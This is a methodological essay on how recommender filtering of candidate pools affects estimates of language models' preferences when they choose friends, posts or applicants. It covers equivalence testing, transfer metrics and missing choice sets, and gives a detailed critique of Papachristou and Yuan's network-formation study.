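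When the options in a pool are nearly identical, their features have tiny standard deviations and the estimated coefficients are very uncertain. Researchers can then add noise to the filter or combine several sources. In one experiment, Bied and colleagues drew recommendations from vacancies that ranked highly on at least one of their two scores.

When researchers plant a known answer, such as one of the chooser's real friends, the filter may remove it or rank it first almost every time. The second result usually means the scorer had information it should not have had. For example, a friend-suggestion model trained on messages two people exchanged after becoming friends will easily "predict" the friendship. Both problems are visible in the stored scores. The basic check is how often the planted option reaches the top K, which Bied and colleagues calculate for the jobs people actually got.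 Restoring a friend the filter removed creates a pool the recommender would never have produced, so those cases need a separate analysis.

Retraining the scorer on the language model's own picks creates a feedback loop. Suppose the model always gives posts by group L 1.65 times the weight of other posts, and each new pool has the same mix as the previous round's picks. If L starts as half the pool, its share of the picks rises to 62, 73, 82 and then 88 percent over four rounds. Someone who looked only at the last round's picks would greatly overestimate the model's preference, which stayed the same throughout. The loop shows up as a steady drift in the pool's mix from one round to the next.

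Sometimes the loop is intentional, as in the simulation by Roytburg and Ippolito, where new comments on a post raise its score in later feeds, as they might on a real platform. Users running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted more than their share of comments, but their lead appeared in the first quarter of a run and shrank slightly afterward. This is consistent with how little votes affected the feed, and a less noisy filter might have produced a growing lead. Studies meant to measure a fixed preference should freeze the scorer, while studies of the loop should save the scores and pools from every round.

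An imitation can work as intended and still not resemble any real platform, so it can be compared with audits of the real system. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports on 1,120 synthetic accounts run on X during the 2024 US presidential election. Compared with the chronological feed of followed accounts, the For You feed showed significantly more political, toxic and right-leaning content, but not significantly more left-leaning content. Left-leaning users saw 80 percent more toxic content, while right-leaning users saw no significant change. An imitation of X's feed from that period should shift the mix in roughly the same way, and one that fills the pool with left-leaning posts is missing something important.

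On some platforms, researchers can collect real filtered pools instead of imitating them. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) used the public interface of the social network Bluesky to record the top 50 posts of 1,366 custom feeds about every ten minutes. A language model could choose directly from lists like these. However, researchers can't adjust the strength of someone else's filter or see the scores of the posts it rejected. They could use the real lists for the main result and an imitation to test different filter strengths.

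If a study has no real feed or portal to compare its imitation with, it should describe the filter by what it does. The filter in the example selects applicants on skills, experience and recruiter clicks. Calling it "a hiring portal" would suggest that the findings apply to LinkedIn or Indeed, and nothing in the example supports that.

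## Testing whether a conclusion survives the change of pool

Once researchers have built both kinds of pool, they can run the same experiment in each and compare the results. Suppose they found in uniform pools that a language model tends to befriend students with similar interests. Their exact claim determines whether that finding also holds in filtered pools.

### What has to survive

Say these are the fitted coefficients, with each feature in the same raw units in both kinds of pool:

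| Feature | Uniform pools | Filtered pools |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Shared connections | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Number of connections | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The coefficients have the same signs and the same order in both kinds of pool. However, a student who is one unit more similar than another has 7.4 times the other's weight in the uniform pools and 2.7 times in the filtered ones. The researchers can still say that the model favors similar students and that similarity has the largest coefficient, but they can't use the strength measured in uniform pools to describe filtered ones.

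Because the order depends on the units, the researchers should divide each feature by its standard deviation in the universe and use the same divisors for every kind of pool.

A company may only want to forecast which applicants a model will pick from the company's own shortlists. Accurate forecasts don't show that the estimated coefficients are right, because a badly wrong coefficient barely affects the forecasts if the applicants differ little on that feature. Researchers should decide whether they are testing the forecasts or the coefficients before they see the picks, because with enough ways to measure agreement, at least one will usually look good.

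### The crossed design

In a *crossed design*, every chooser and every prompt appears with every kind of pool. For example, researchers could pair each of 300 student profiles with four kinds of pool: uniform, strictly filtered, and two intermediate levels from a noisy filter. Five calls for each combination would make 6,000 calls in total. Any difference in results between the pools can't come from different students or different wording.

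The model version also has to stay the same. Providers update their models, so a study that ran its uniform pools in March and its filtered pools in June might be comparing two models. Testing both kinds of pool in random order within one run avoids this. All lists should be the same length, and researchers should reshuffle the options before every call.

The five calls provide less information when the pool is strictly filtered than when it is uniform or noisy. For the uniform and noisy pools, each call can use a new draw. A strict filter always returns the same fifteen candidates for a given student, so only the order changes, and the model will often repeat its pick. If the correlation between calls is 0.8, five calls give about as much information as 1.2 independent ones (5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8)). Adding student profiles helps much more than adding calls.

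The standard errors have to account for this repetition. A simple method is to resample whole students, with all their choices, and refit the model several hundred times. The spread of the refitted coefficients gives the standard error. Resampling single calls would treat repeated picks as independent evidence and make the results look too precise.

Some pools of each kind should also contain the same pairs of options, so that researchers can check whether the odds of choosing one option over the other change between kinds of pool. Because these pairs are included by design, it is cleaner to analyze those pools separately.

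### One fit for all the pools

Researchers can fit a single conditional logit to all the choices. Let F be 0 for a uniform pool and 1 for a filtered one. The score of option j is then

b·x_j + F·(d·x_j)

Here b contains the coefficients in uniform pools, and d contains how much each one changes in filtered pools. Statisticians call d an *interaction* between the features and the type of pool. F has no coefficient of its own because it is the same for every option on a list and would cancel. With intermediate filters, each level of filtering can have its own d.

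If every feature has its own d, the joint fit gives the same estimates as two separate fits, but makes it easy to test all the changes together. This helps because a study of four models, five networks and three coefficients involves sixty comparisons, and about three of them would be significant at the 5 percent level even if nothing had changed.

The joint fit can also check for a change in noise. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) shows that, in a simple logit, such a change divides every coefficient by the same number. Researchers can fit one version in which filtering has this effect and another in which it changes each feature's coefficient separately. If the second version fits no better, the trade-offs between the features have probably stayed the same.

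Ratios of coefficients give the same information and are easier to read. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) describes how economists fix the coefficient on cost at −1, so that every other coefficient becomes an amount of money. Ratios are unreliable when the denominator is close to zero, because a small error in it then changes the ratio a lot.

Another option is to replace F with the average features of each pool. Tomlinson and colleagues use such a model, in which the coefficient on price, for instance, can rise or fall with the average star rating of the hotels on the list. This approach uses the differences between individual pools as well as the difference between the two types. But they also prove that, under certain assumptions, nearly the same pattern appears when people with different tastes receive lists matched to those tastes, even if the other options don't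 affect anyone's choice. The analysis is therefore much easier to interpret when the same choosers see every kind of pool.

### Different, equivalent or unresolved

Suppose the coefficient on a shared favorite subject is 0.80 in uniform pools, with a standard error of 0.10, and 0.50 in filtered pools, with a standard error of 0.15. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.18. The difference is 0.30, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.05 to 0.65.

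Since the interval includes zero, the researchers haven't shown that the preference changed. The filter may still have removed most of it, so they haven't shown that it stayed the same either. They can say that the preference kept the same sign, because the interval for the filtered pools alone is entirely positive, from 0.21 to 0.79.

Papers often describe such a result as "no significant difference" and then treat the preference as robust. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. A study with very few choices would almost always find no significant difference.

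To support a claim of sameness, researchers need an *equivalence test*. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run one test to rule out a difference above the margin and another to rule out a difference below minus the margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends this method, known as *two one-sided tests*. With each test at the 5 percent level, this is equivalent to checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

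The worked example fails with a margin of 0.25, because its 90 percent interval runs from 0.00 to 0.60. Here it is beside three other possible results:

| Difference (standard error) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (0.18) | −0.05 to 0.65 | 0.00 to 0.60 | unresolved |
| 0.05 (0.08) | −0.11 to 0.21 | −0.08 to 0.18 | equivalent |
| 0.15 (0.05) | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.23 | different, but by less than the margin |
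| 0.60 (0.10) | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.44 to 0.76 | different, and by more than the margin |

The third result is common in large studies. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, has more than 11,000 paired trials and notes that even trivial effects become statistically significant at that size.

Choosing the margin takes judgment. For a yes/no feature, a margin of 0.25 lets the weight advantage differ between pools by a factor of up to 1.28. Tomek and colleagues give an example from pharmacology, where two drugs count as equivalent if the 90 percent interval for their ratio lies between 0.80 and 1.25, which corresponds to a margin of 0.22 for coefficients. But a factor of 1.25 could be far too large if the feature is an applicant's gender and the model screens thousands of people. Researchers should state the margin in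 advance and explain why they chose it.

People often don't set a numerical margin in advance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none of them had one.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the smallest margin that the data support, which avoids having to choose one. In the worked example, this margin is 0.30 + 1.645 × 0.18 ≈ 0.60. The researchers could say that the coefficients probably differ by less than 0.60, and readers could decide whether that is close enough.

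If the claim covers several coefficients, each has to pass its own equivalence test. The individual tests don't need to be stricter, but the study needs more data. If three independent tests each have an 80 percent chance of passing, all three will pass only 51 percent of the time.

### How many choices the test needs

A crossed design can reduce the uncertainty in the difference between the two estimates. The same students appear in both kinds of pool, so a sample that happens to produce a high coefficient in one will often do so in the other. If the two estimates in the worked example had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would fall from 0.18 to 0.13. The 95 percent interval would then run from 0.04 to 0.56, and the difference would be significant.

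Without that correlation, the researchers would need about four and a half times as many choices for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within 0.25, assuming the true difference is zero. If the true difference were 0.10, they would need about nine times as many.

Singh's formula underestimates the number of test questions needed when the true difference is zero. It aims for an 80 percent chance of success but gives about 60 percent, because the result has to pass both one-sided tests. For one comparison of two compressed models, it gives 2,730 questions when about 3,780 are needed.

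A simulation is safer, and it can include the actual pools:

1. Build the pools exactly as in the planned study.
2. Assume a set of coefficients for each kind of pool. To plan an equivalence test, make them the same.
3. Draw a pick from each pool with the probabilities that the logit gives.
4. Run the complete planned analysis on these picks.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about a thousand times and count how often the analysis reaches the right conclusion.

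If the real study will call the model several times on the same list, the simulation should include the correlation between those calls, for example by giving each candidate a random bonus that stays the same from call to call.

Simulations often show that filtered pools need more choices than uniform ones. In the earlier example, filtering cut the standard deviation of a similarity score from 0.5 to 0.2. Showing equivalence within 0.25 per unit would take about 6,700 independent choices, with 1,900 in uniform pools and 4,800 in filtered ones. Splitting the choices evenly between the two kinds of pool would raise the total to about 7,950.

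### Predicting one kind of pool from the other

Researchers can also fit the model on choices from uniform pools and test how well it predicts choices from filtered ones. Even a perfect model can't predict random choices, so they need a baseline, and a good one is the same kind of model fitted on filtered choices. They fit both models on one half of the students and test them on the filtered choices of the other half.

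Suppose five of the ten posts in every filtered pool belong to group L. The coefficient for L is 0.8 in uniform pools and 0.5 in filtered ones. *Log loss*, a standard measure of error, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the option that was picked.

| Prediction for the filtered pools | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Blind guess | 2.303 |
| Model fitted on uniform pools | 2.283 |
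| Model fitted on filtered pools | 2.272 |

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) defines *transfer deterioration* as the error of the transferred model divided by the error of one fitted on the new data. Here the ratio is 1.005, but it understates the loss from using the wrong pools, because most of the log loss is randomness that no model could remove. For choices this noisy, it is more informative to compare how much each model improves on a blind guess. The filtered fit improves on it by 0.030 and the uniform fit by 0.020, so the uniform fit achieves only 66 percent of the available improvement.

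*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a similar measure for a single setting, called *completeness*, which is the share of the explainable variation that a model accounts for.

Flexible models can do badly on this test. Andrews and colleagues compared economic models of risk with machine-learning algorithms at predicting how much people valued various lotteries. Within the same group of people, the algorithms were usually slightly better. When the researchers fitted on some groups and predicted others, a leading economic model's errors were mostly between 1.02 and 2.62 times the best achievable error, and a random forest's were between 1.02 and 6.42 times. The algorithms had trouble mainly when the new group had seen different lotteries. When the lotteries were the same, all the methods did about equally well.

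A recommender also changes the options, so a flexible model fitted on uniform pools might predict filtered picks poorly even if the language model chose by the same rule in both. A simple logit fitted on the uniform pools is a better choice for predicting the filtered picks, and flexible models should be used only to estimate how well any model could predict them.

Testing in only one kind of pool can be misleading. Tomlinson and colleagues simulated choosers with different tastes whose pools increasingly matched those tastes. As the match became closer, a simple logit predicted new choices from matched pools better and choices from random pools worse. Researchers who had only the matched pools would have thought their model was improving. A model that included both the choosers' tastes and the effects of the other options predicted choices well in both kinds of pool.

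### What common agreement measures leave out

Some studies summarize agreement between pools in a single number. Papachristou and Yuan use the Spearman correlation and the total variation distance, and also report average marginal effects. All three can make results look more or less robust than they are.

The *Spearman correlation* compares the order of two sets of numbers. With three coefficients, it can take only four values. If the order is purely random, they have these probabilities:

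| Spearman correlation | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3 |
| −0.5 | 1 in 3 |
| −1 | 1 in 6 |

A correlation of 1 in a single network is weak evidence, because it happens by chance one time in six. The same result in each of five independent networks would be much stronger, because the chance of that is 1 in 7,776.

Even a high rank correlation between the coefficients from the two pools would only be evidence about their order. The coefficients 2.0, 0.4 and 0.1 have a perfect rank correlation with 0.5, −0.3 and −0.9, although two of the three signs have changed. The rank correlation between 2.00, 0.41 and 0.40 and 2.00, 0.40 and 0.41 is only 0.5, although the differences are negligible. Reporting the coefficients and their intervals takes only a little more space than reporting the correlation.

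The total variation distance does take account of size, but it depends on which pools the researchers average over. Return to the two fits with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.5 for posts by group L. These are the distances between their predictions for pools of ten posts:

| L posts in the pool | Share of picks with 0.8 | Share of picks with 0.5 | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8% | 15.5% | 0.043 |
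| 5 | 69.0% | 62.2% | 0.068 |
| 9 | 95.2% | 93.7% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If a recommender fills the pool with L posts, the two fits seem to agree almost perfectly, because the pool leaves little room for them to differ. Papachristou and Yuan define the distance between fits as an average over pools but do not specify which pools they use when one fit comes from uniform pools and the other from filtered ones. Researchers should report the distance for both kinds of pool.

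A small distance can also be hard to interpret without a comparison. In the pool with five L posts, the distance between the fits is 0.068, which is more than half the distance of 0.122 between the fit with a coefficient of 0.5 and a blind draw. Random errors tend to increase the distance because it can't be negative. Splitting the choices from one kind of pool in half and comparing the two fits gives a rough estimate of how large the distance would be if nothing had changed.

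The *average marginal effect* is meant to be easier to understand than a coefficient. It measures how much an option's probability changes when one of its features rises slightly, as a rate per unit. For a conditional logit, this is b·p·(1 − p), where p is the option's current probability, averaged over all options and pools. The effect therefore changes with the pool even when b does not. With a coefficient of 2, it takes these values:

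| Pool | Average marginal effect |
|---|---|
| 5 equally attractive options | 0.320 |
| 15 equally attractive options | 0.124 |
| 15 options, one with a 90% chance and the rest equal | 0.025 |

The marginal effect is useful for predicting what would happen in a particular kind of pool, but it is a poor test of whether the model uses the same rule to choose in two different kinds of pool.

The published marginal effects for GPT-4o mini on the Caltech network are also too large. The coefficient on similarity is 9 percent higher in the filtered pools, but its marginal effect is 42 percent higher, at 1.85 instead of 1.30. Since p·(1 − p) is never more than a quarter, the effect can't exceed a quarter of the coefficient, or about 0.6 here. All three of the model's effects on this network are about 61 percent of their coefficients in uniform pools and about 80 percent in filtered ones, as we would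 expect if Papachristou and Yuan had calculated b·(1 − p), the proportional change in an option's probability. Most of the 42 percent increase would then come from lower predicted probabilities in the filtered pools. Papachristou and Yuan interpret the larger effects as a sign that the recommender amplifies the strongest tendency, but for this model and network, the coefficients show much less amplification.

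### When nobody recorded the pool

Logs from deployed systems often record what a model picked but not what else was on the list. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) points out that a pick from a list of one reveals nothing about preferences, while a pick from the full set of items reveals that the chooser preferred it to everything else. Without the list, an analyst can't tell how much a pick reveals.

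Analysts often assume that the model could have picked any post on the platform, which can reverse the preference they find. Suppose posts by group L make up 20 percent of a platform, but a recommender fills 60 percent of each feed with them. The language model gives an L post only a third of the weight of other posts, so L gets 33 percent of its picks. An analyst who compares this with 20 percent would wrongly conclude that the model prefers L and gives its posts twice the weight of others.

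As in the friends-of-friends example from Overgoor and colleagues, the analyst can't discover the mistake by looking harder at the picks.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this problem in robots that learn what people want by watching them. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

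Freedman and colleagues used simulations to test different mistakes about which options a person had. A simulated person chose the best available path across a grid that contained patches of lava, and a robot tried to work out from the choice how much the person disliked lava and long walks. The robot was sometimes wrong about which paths had been available. The researchers then measured how much worse the robot's own path was than the one it would have chosen if it had known the person's actual options.

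In most cases the mistake made no difference to the robot's path. The average loss was 2.06 when the robot's list included a better path that the person didn't have and left out some of the person's real options. It was 0.23 when the list included the better path and all the real options. A few very large losses accounted for much of the 2.06 average. In the worst cases, the person's path was the worst one on the robot's list, so the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

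Some mistakes cancel out on average. The expected loss is exactly zero if the person would pick the same path from either list and each list is equally likely to be the real one or the one the robot assumes. Because of these results, Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err on the side of assuming a large list.

That advice doesn't suit the analysis of recommender logs. It was based on mostly random lists, but a recommender leaves out options for reasons related to their features. In the example of the L posts, the analyst assumed the largest possible list and got the sign wrong. The advice was also based on how well the robot acted, and a robot can act well with a rather inaccurate idea of someone's preferences.

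Economists have studied what an analyst can infer from a pick when they know only that the list contained at least a certain number of options. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) gives the exact limit. If there are 700 eligible students and each list has at least fifteen, the pick must be among the chooser's best 686. That conclusion is nearly useless, which shows how much information is lost when the analyst doesn't have the list.

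Another approach is to rebuild the list of candidates from earlier picks. If a model has chosen fifty times from the same unrecorded page, every option it picked was on that page. But popular options are more likely to enter the rebuilt list, so the analysis generally needs a correction like McFadden's. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, shows that the correction cancels if the list, the features and the chooser's behavior stay the same and there are enough earlier picks. A feed that changes every few minutes doesn't meet these conditions.

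Assumptions about the list can greatly change estimates from real data. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimates the share each brand would have if every buyer considered every brand. In one market, a brand's estimated share was 17 percent when the analysis treated the lists as known and 50 percent when it treated them as unknown.

Researchers who study language models have an easier solution than economists do, because they can usually rerun the model with the original prompt and a new list that they record. If the log includes the time of each choice and the company has kept the old version of its recommender, they may also be able to rebuild the original lists.

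A log that records the lists is much more useful, even if they were all filtered. Tomlinson and colleagues estimate how likely each hotel search on Expedia was to produce the list the user saw, then give more weight to choices from unlikely lists. This approximates the choices users would have made if the lists had not depended on the user, and it greatly reduced the apparent importance of a low price. The method works only if each user could have received any of the lists. A strict filter always gives a user the same list, so there is nothing to reweight. A noisy filter can produce other lists with known probabilities, so platforms have a good reason to add a little noise and record it.

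### From results to conclusions

The table applies when the lists have the same length, the options are in random order, and the researchers set their margin in advance. "Pair odds" are the odds between two options that appear together in both kinds of pool.

| Pattern of results | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Raw coefficients are equivalent and pair odds are steady | The preference holds in both kinds of pool, to within the margin |
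| The selection gap or marginal effect changes, but the raw coefficients are equivalent | The mix of options explains the change, and there is no sign of a different rule |
| Signs and order agree, but sizes differ by more than the margin | The direction and order carry over to the other pool, but the strength does not |
| All coefficients shrink by the same factor | The choices are probably noisier, with the same trade-offs between features |
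| Coefficients differ, but pair odds are steady | The analysis probably lacks a feature or uses the wrong curve |
| Pair odds change by more than they do between repeated runs | The other options affect the choice |
| Coefficients also change with a placebo filter | Something in the procedure is wrong, and the main comparison has to wait |
| The interval for the difference includes zero and extends beyond the margin | The question is unresolved, and the study needs more choices |
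| The uniform fit predicts filtered picks almost as well as the filtered fit, but the coefficients are uncertain | Forecasts carry over to similar pools, but the strength of each preference is unknown |
| The log has picks but no lists | The picks alone can't establish a preference |

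## The direct comparison: language models choosing friends and colleagues

Papachristou and Yuan tested the effect of the pool directly by having language models choose contacts in the same real networks from uniformly random pools and from pools filtered by a recommender. In nearly all of the twenty comparisons (four models on five networks), each of the three tendencies kept its direction when the pool changed. Their order stayed the same in only half of the comparisons, and their strength often changed a lot. Errors in the tables make some of the exact sizes unreliable.

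### The networks and the task

Three of the networks record Facebook friendships at Caltech (769 members), Swarthmore (1,659) and the University of Chicago (6,591). The fourth links people in Andorra who phoned each other, and the fifth links managers and subordinates in a company who exchanged calls or texts.

For each chooser, Papachristou and Yuan removed one real contact at random, then had the model play the chooser and pick a new one. In the college networks, the profiles included details such as accommodation, high school and graduation year, along with a list of current friends. Papachristou and Yuan left out gender because earlier research had found gender bias in language models, so the results don't show whether the models would have favored men or women.

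The main comparison used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The models saw fifteen candidates at a time in the college networks and five in the other two. The uniform pools were not strictly uniform because they also contained the contact that the researchers had removed. In an additional test on the college networks, GPT-4 picked the removed contact 1.9 to 3.2 times as often as expected by chance.

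The analysis is a conditional logit with three features. The score of candidate j for chooser i is

a·log(d_j) + h·log(w_ij) + t·log(c_ij)

where d_j is the candidate's number of connections, w_ij is the number of attributes the two people have in common, and c_ij is the number of connections they share. The coefficients a, h and t measure preferential attachment, homophily and triadic closure. Because the features are logarithms, doubling the number of common attributes multiplies a candidate's weight by 2^h.

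If c_ij is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, so a positive t would give strangers no chance of being chosen. A fit therefore has to replace zeros with some small number, and the estimate of t depends on which one. The gap in the logarithm between a stranger and someone with one shared connection is 2.3 if zero becomes 0.1 and 4.6 if it becomes 0.01, so t has to be half as large in the second case to produce the same odds. Random pools contain more strangers than filtered ones, so the choice of replacement mostly affects the uniform results and could create a difference between the pools by itself.

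### What the recommender selected

The recommender is a *logistic regression*, which turns a weighted sum of features into the probability that two people are linked. It uses five features:

- the similarity of the two people's attributes
- their number of shared connections
- the product of their numbers of connections
- the Adamic–Adar index, which gives more credit for shared connections who know few people
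- the *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of shared connections divided by the number of different people that at least one of them knows

Papachristou and Yuan trained the recommender on equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, after removing the real contacts but before the models had added any. Neither the removed links nor the models' picks could therefore influence its weights. But the recommender updated the features as the network grew, so early picks could slightly change later pools.

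These are four of the five fitted weights. The weight on the product of the two people's connection counts is tiny because the product is large. *AUC* is the chance that the recommender scores a random linked pair above a random unlinked one.

| Network | Similarity | Shared connections | Jaccard | Adamic–Adar | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 0.51 | −0.94 | 9.95 | 4.98 | 95.2% |
| Swarthmore | 0.33 | −0.86 | 29.05 | 4.58 | 94.8% |
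| Chicago | 0.55 | −1.54 | 59.59 | 8.34 | 97.1% |
| Andorra | 0.22 | −2.07 | 96.16 | 13.27 | 92.4% |
| Company | 0.41 | −1.91 | 24.76 | 14.60 | 98.9% |

The negative weights on shared connections are misleading, because each shared connection also raises the Adamic–Adar index. At Caltech, a shared friend who has 50 friends adds 4.98/ln(50) − 0.94 = 0.33 to the score, and usually a little more through the Jaccard similarity. Leaving out the Jaccard similarity, a shared friend lowers the score only if they have more than about 200 friends. Ten shared friends with 50 friends each add 3.3, as much as six or seven common attributes, so the recommender selected mostly on shared connections.

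The high AUC figures come from distinguishing friends from random strangers, which is an easy test, so they don't show how well the recommender chose the top fifteen.

The recommender also scored candidates on the same three features whose effects the researchers then estimated. This can narrow the range of each feature and change how the features correlate. Including all three in the logit corrects for both problems only if the logit is otherwise correctly specified, and there are at least two reasons to doubt that.

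The analysis counts all common attributes equally, but a model might give more weight to graduation year than to high school. If the recommender favors people in the same year, because they tend to share friends, then two common attributes will include graduation year more often in filtered pools than in random ones. The prompt also listed each candidate's friends, so a model could respond to the proportion of friends two people share, but the analysis includes only the number.

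### Direction, order and strength

In the article published in *PNAS Nexus* in December 2025, Papachristou and Yuan conclude that the models' tendencies are "largely consistent across different candidate selection strategies." They base this on high Spearman correlations and low total variation distances in most comparisons, though both measures can miss important differences. They also write that filtering "amplifies the dominant mechanism," which is usually homophily in the college networks and preferential attachment in the company.

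The similarity coefficients in the August 2025 preprint include clear support for this and clear exceptions:

| Model and network | Uniform pools | Filtered pools |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Caltech | 2.43 | 4.13 |
| GPT-3.5, Caltech | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3, company | −0.36 | 1.05 |

For Llama 3 at Caltech, doubling the number of common attributes multiplies a candidate's weight by 5.4 in uniform pools and 17.5 in filtered ones. For GPT-3.5, it multiplies the weight by 1.6 in uniform pools but only 1.06 in filtered ones, where the preference almost disappears. The reversal in the company network may be a misprint.

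The supplement's average marginal effects provide a check on all twenty comparisons. Their sizes are not comparable between pools, but within a single fit, each effect should equal its coefficient multiplied by the same positive number, as it did for GPT-4o mini at Caltech. The three effects should therefore have the same signs, order and ratios as the coefficients. Each cell gives the effect in uniform pools, then in filtered pools.

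| Network | Model | Number of connections | Similarity | Shared connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Claude 3.5 | 0.39 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 1.62 | 0.47 → 0.18 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.18 → 0.14 | 0.61 → 0.07 | −0.05 → −0.56 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.21 → 0.17 | 1.30 → 1.85 | 0.27 → 0.27 |
| | Llama 3 | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.96 → 1.82 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| Swarthmore | Claude 3.5 | 0.29 → 1.07 | 0.60 → 1.03 | 0.44 → 0.80 |
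| | GPT-3.5 | 0.18 → 0.13 | 0.44 → 0.10 | 0.00 → −0.08 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.12 → 0.23 | 1.01 → 2.03 | 0.26 → 0.31 |
| | Llama 3 | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.99 → 1.52 | 0.26 → 0.69 |
| Chicago | Claude 3.5 | 0.35 → 0.66 | 0.64 → 1.47 | 0.32 → 0.15 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.21 → 0.13 | 0.45 → −0.08 | −0.02 → 0.17 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.13 → 0.27 | 1.03 → 2.82 | 0.24 → −0.60 |
| | Llama 3 | 0.21 → 0.19 | 1.27 → 1.97 | 0.16 → 0.37 |
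| Company | Claude 3.5 | 0.43 → 1.39 | −1.47 → −0.66 | 0.68 → 0.12 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.83 → 1.30 | −0.74 → −0.27 | −0.02 → −0.70 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.89 → 2.06 | −0.55 → −0.32 | 0.56 → 0.44 |
| | Llama 3 | 0.66 → 1.02 | 0.23 → 0.75 | 0.45 → 0.26 |
| Andorra | Claude 3.5 | 0.40 → 0.30 | 1.45 → 1.40 | −0.11 → −0.32 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.43 → 0.25 | 0.17 → −0.06 | −0.19 → −0.35 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.31 → 0.08 | 2.00 → 2.54 | −0.05 → −0.45 |
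| | Llama 3 | 0.19 → 0.33 | 1.92 → 2.24 | −0.02 → −0.08 |

The signs of the effects are the most stable result. Of the 60 effects, 55 have the same sign in both kinds of pool, four change sign, and one rounds to 0.00 in uniform pools. Three of the four that change sign involve GPT-3.5. The effect of a candidate's number of connections is positive in all 40 fits.

The order of the three effects is less stable. It is the same in both kinds of pool in ten of the twenty comparisons, while about three would match if the orders were random. For GPT-3.5 at Chicago, the order reverses completely. In the college networks, similarity has the largest effect in uniform pools for every model, although it ties with shared connections for Claude at Caltech. In filtered pools, similarity still has the largest effect in eight of nine cases for the three newer models, but in none for GPT-3.5.

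In the ninth case, Claude at Swarthmore, the number of connections moved from last place to first. Its effect is nearly tied with that of similarity, at 1.07 against 1.03, so their order means little. But the ratio of the connections effect to the similarity effect rose from 0.48 to 1.04. That ratio fell at Caltech and Chicago, so Claude does not consistently favor popular people more in filtered pools.

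GPT-3.5 is the most consistent exception. In uniform pools, it favored similar candidates in every network except the company, but in filtered pools, the effect of similarity was close to zero in those four networks. If the logit model were correct, a narrower range of similarity would not shrink the coefficient, so the drop needs another explanation. GPT-3.5 may have responded to large differences in similarity but not to small ones, or other details in the profiles may have mattered more once the candidates were alike. The coefficients can't distinguish between these explanations, and placing the same pair of candidates in both kinds of pool would be a better test.

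### Does filtering amplify the dominant tendency?

The marginal effect of similarity rose in nine of the twelve college comparisons, and the three exceptions were again all from GPT-3.5. This result makes the evidence for amplification look stronger than it is, because marginal effects can rise much more than the coefficients do, as they did for GPT-4o mini at Caltech.

Ratios within each fit avoid this problem because a change in noise would not affect them, and they mostly support Papachristou and Yuan. In eight of nine college comparisons for the three newer models, the effect of similarity grew relative to the effect of the number of connections. For Llama 3 at Caltech, the effect of similarity went from about 9 times as large to about 18 times as large.

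The preprint's supplement claims more broadly that filtering generally amplifies both homophily and preferential attachment. The claim about preferential attachment is hard to support, because the marginal effect of the number of connections rose in ten comparisons and fell in ten.

In the company network, the number of connections became more important for all four models, as the published article reports. The article also reports that similarity had the largest coefficient there and that it was negative, but the marginal effects support this only for Claude in uniform pools. Filtering weakened the negative effect of similarity by about 40 to 65 percent in the three models that showed it.

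Papachristou and Yuan attribute the negative effect to "career-advancement dynamics," because the subordinates' stated reasons showed that they preferred to connect with managers. But a coefficient on similarity can't measure a preference for managers specifically. If a negative coefficient applied equally to everyone, it would also imply that managers prefer subordinates. A separate coefficient for the candidate's role would measure the preference for managers directly.

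Filtering may also have left little information about this preference. The recommender scored similar people higher, so filtered pools probably contained fewer people in a different role. If 90 percent of the candidates had the same role as the chooser, 59 percent (0.9^5) of random five-person pools would contain only people in that role.

### Figures that cannot all be right

The reversal for Llama 3 in the company network may not have happened. The coefficient in uniform pools is −0.36, but the marginal effect for the same fit is +0.23. A marginal effect must have the same sign as its coefficient, so one of the two is wrong. If the coefficient should be +0.36, Llama favored people like itself in both kinds of pool, and the preference increased rather than reversed.

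GPT-4o mini's coefficients and log-likelihood in uniform pools are identical for Swarthmore and Chicago. The marginal effects show that this is an error, and the Chicago row appears to be the copy. The effect of shared connections is 26 percent of the effect of similarity at Swarthmore and 23 percent at Chicago. Even allowing for rounding, those ratios are too far apart to come from the same coefficients.

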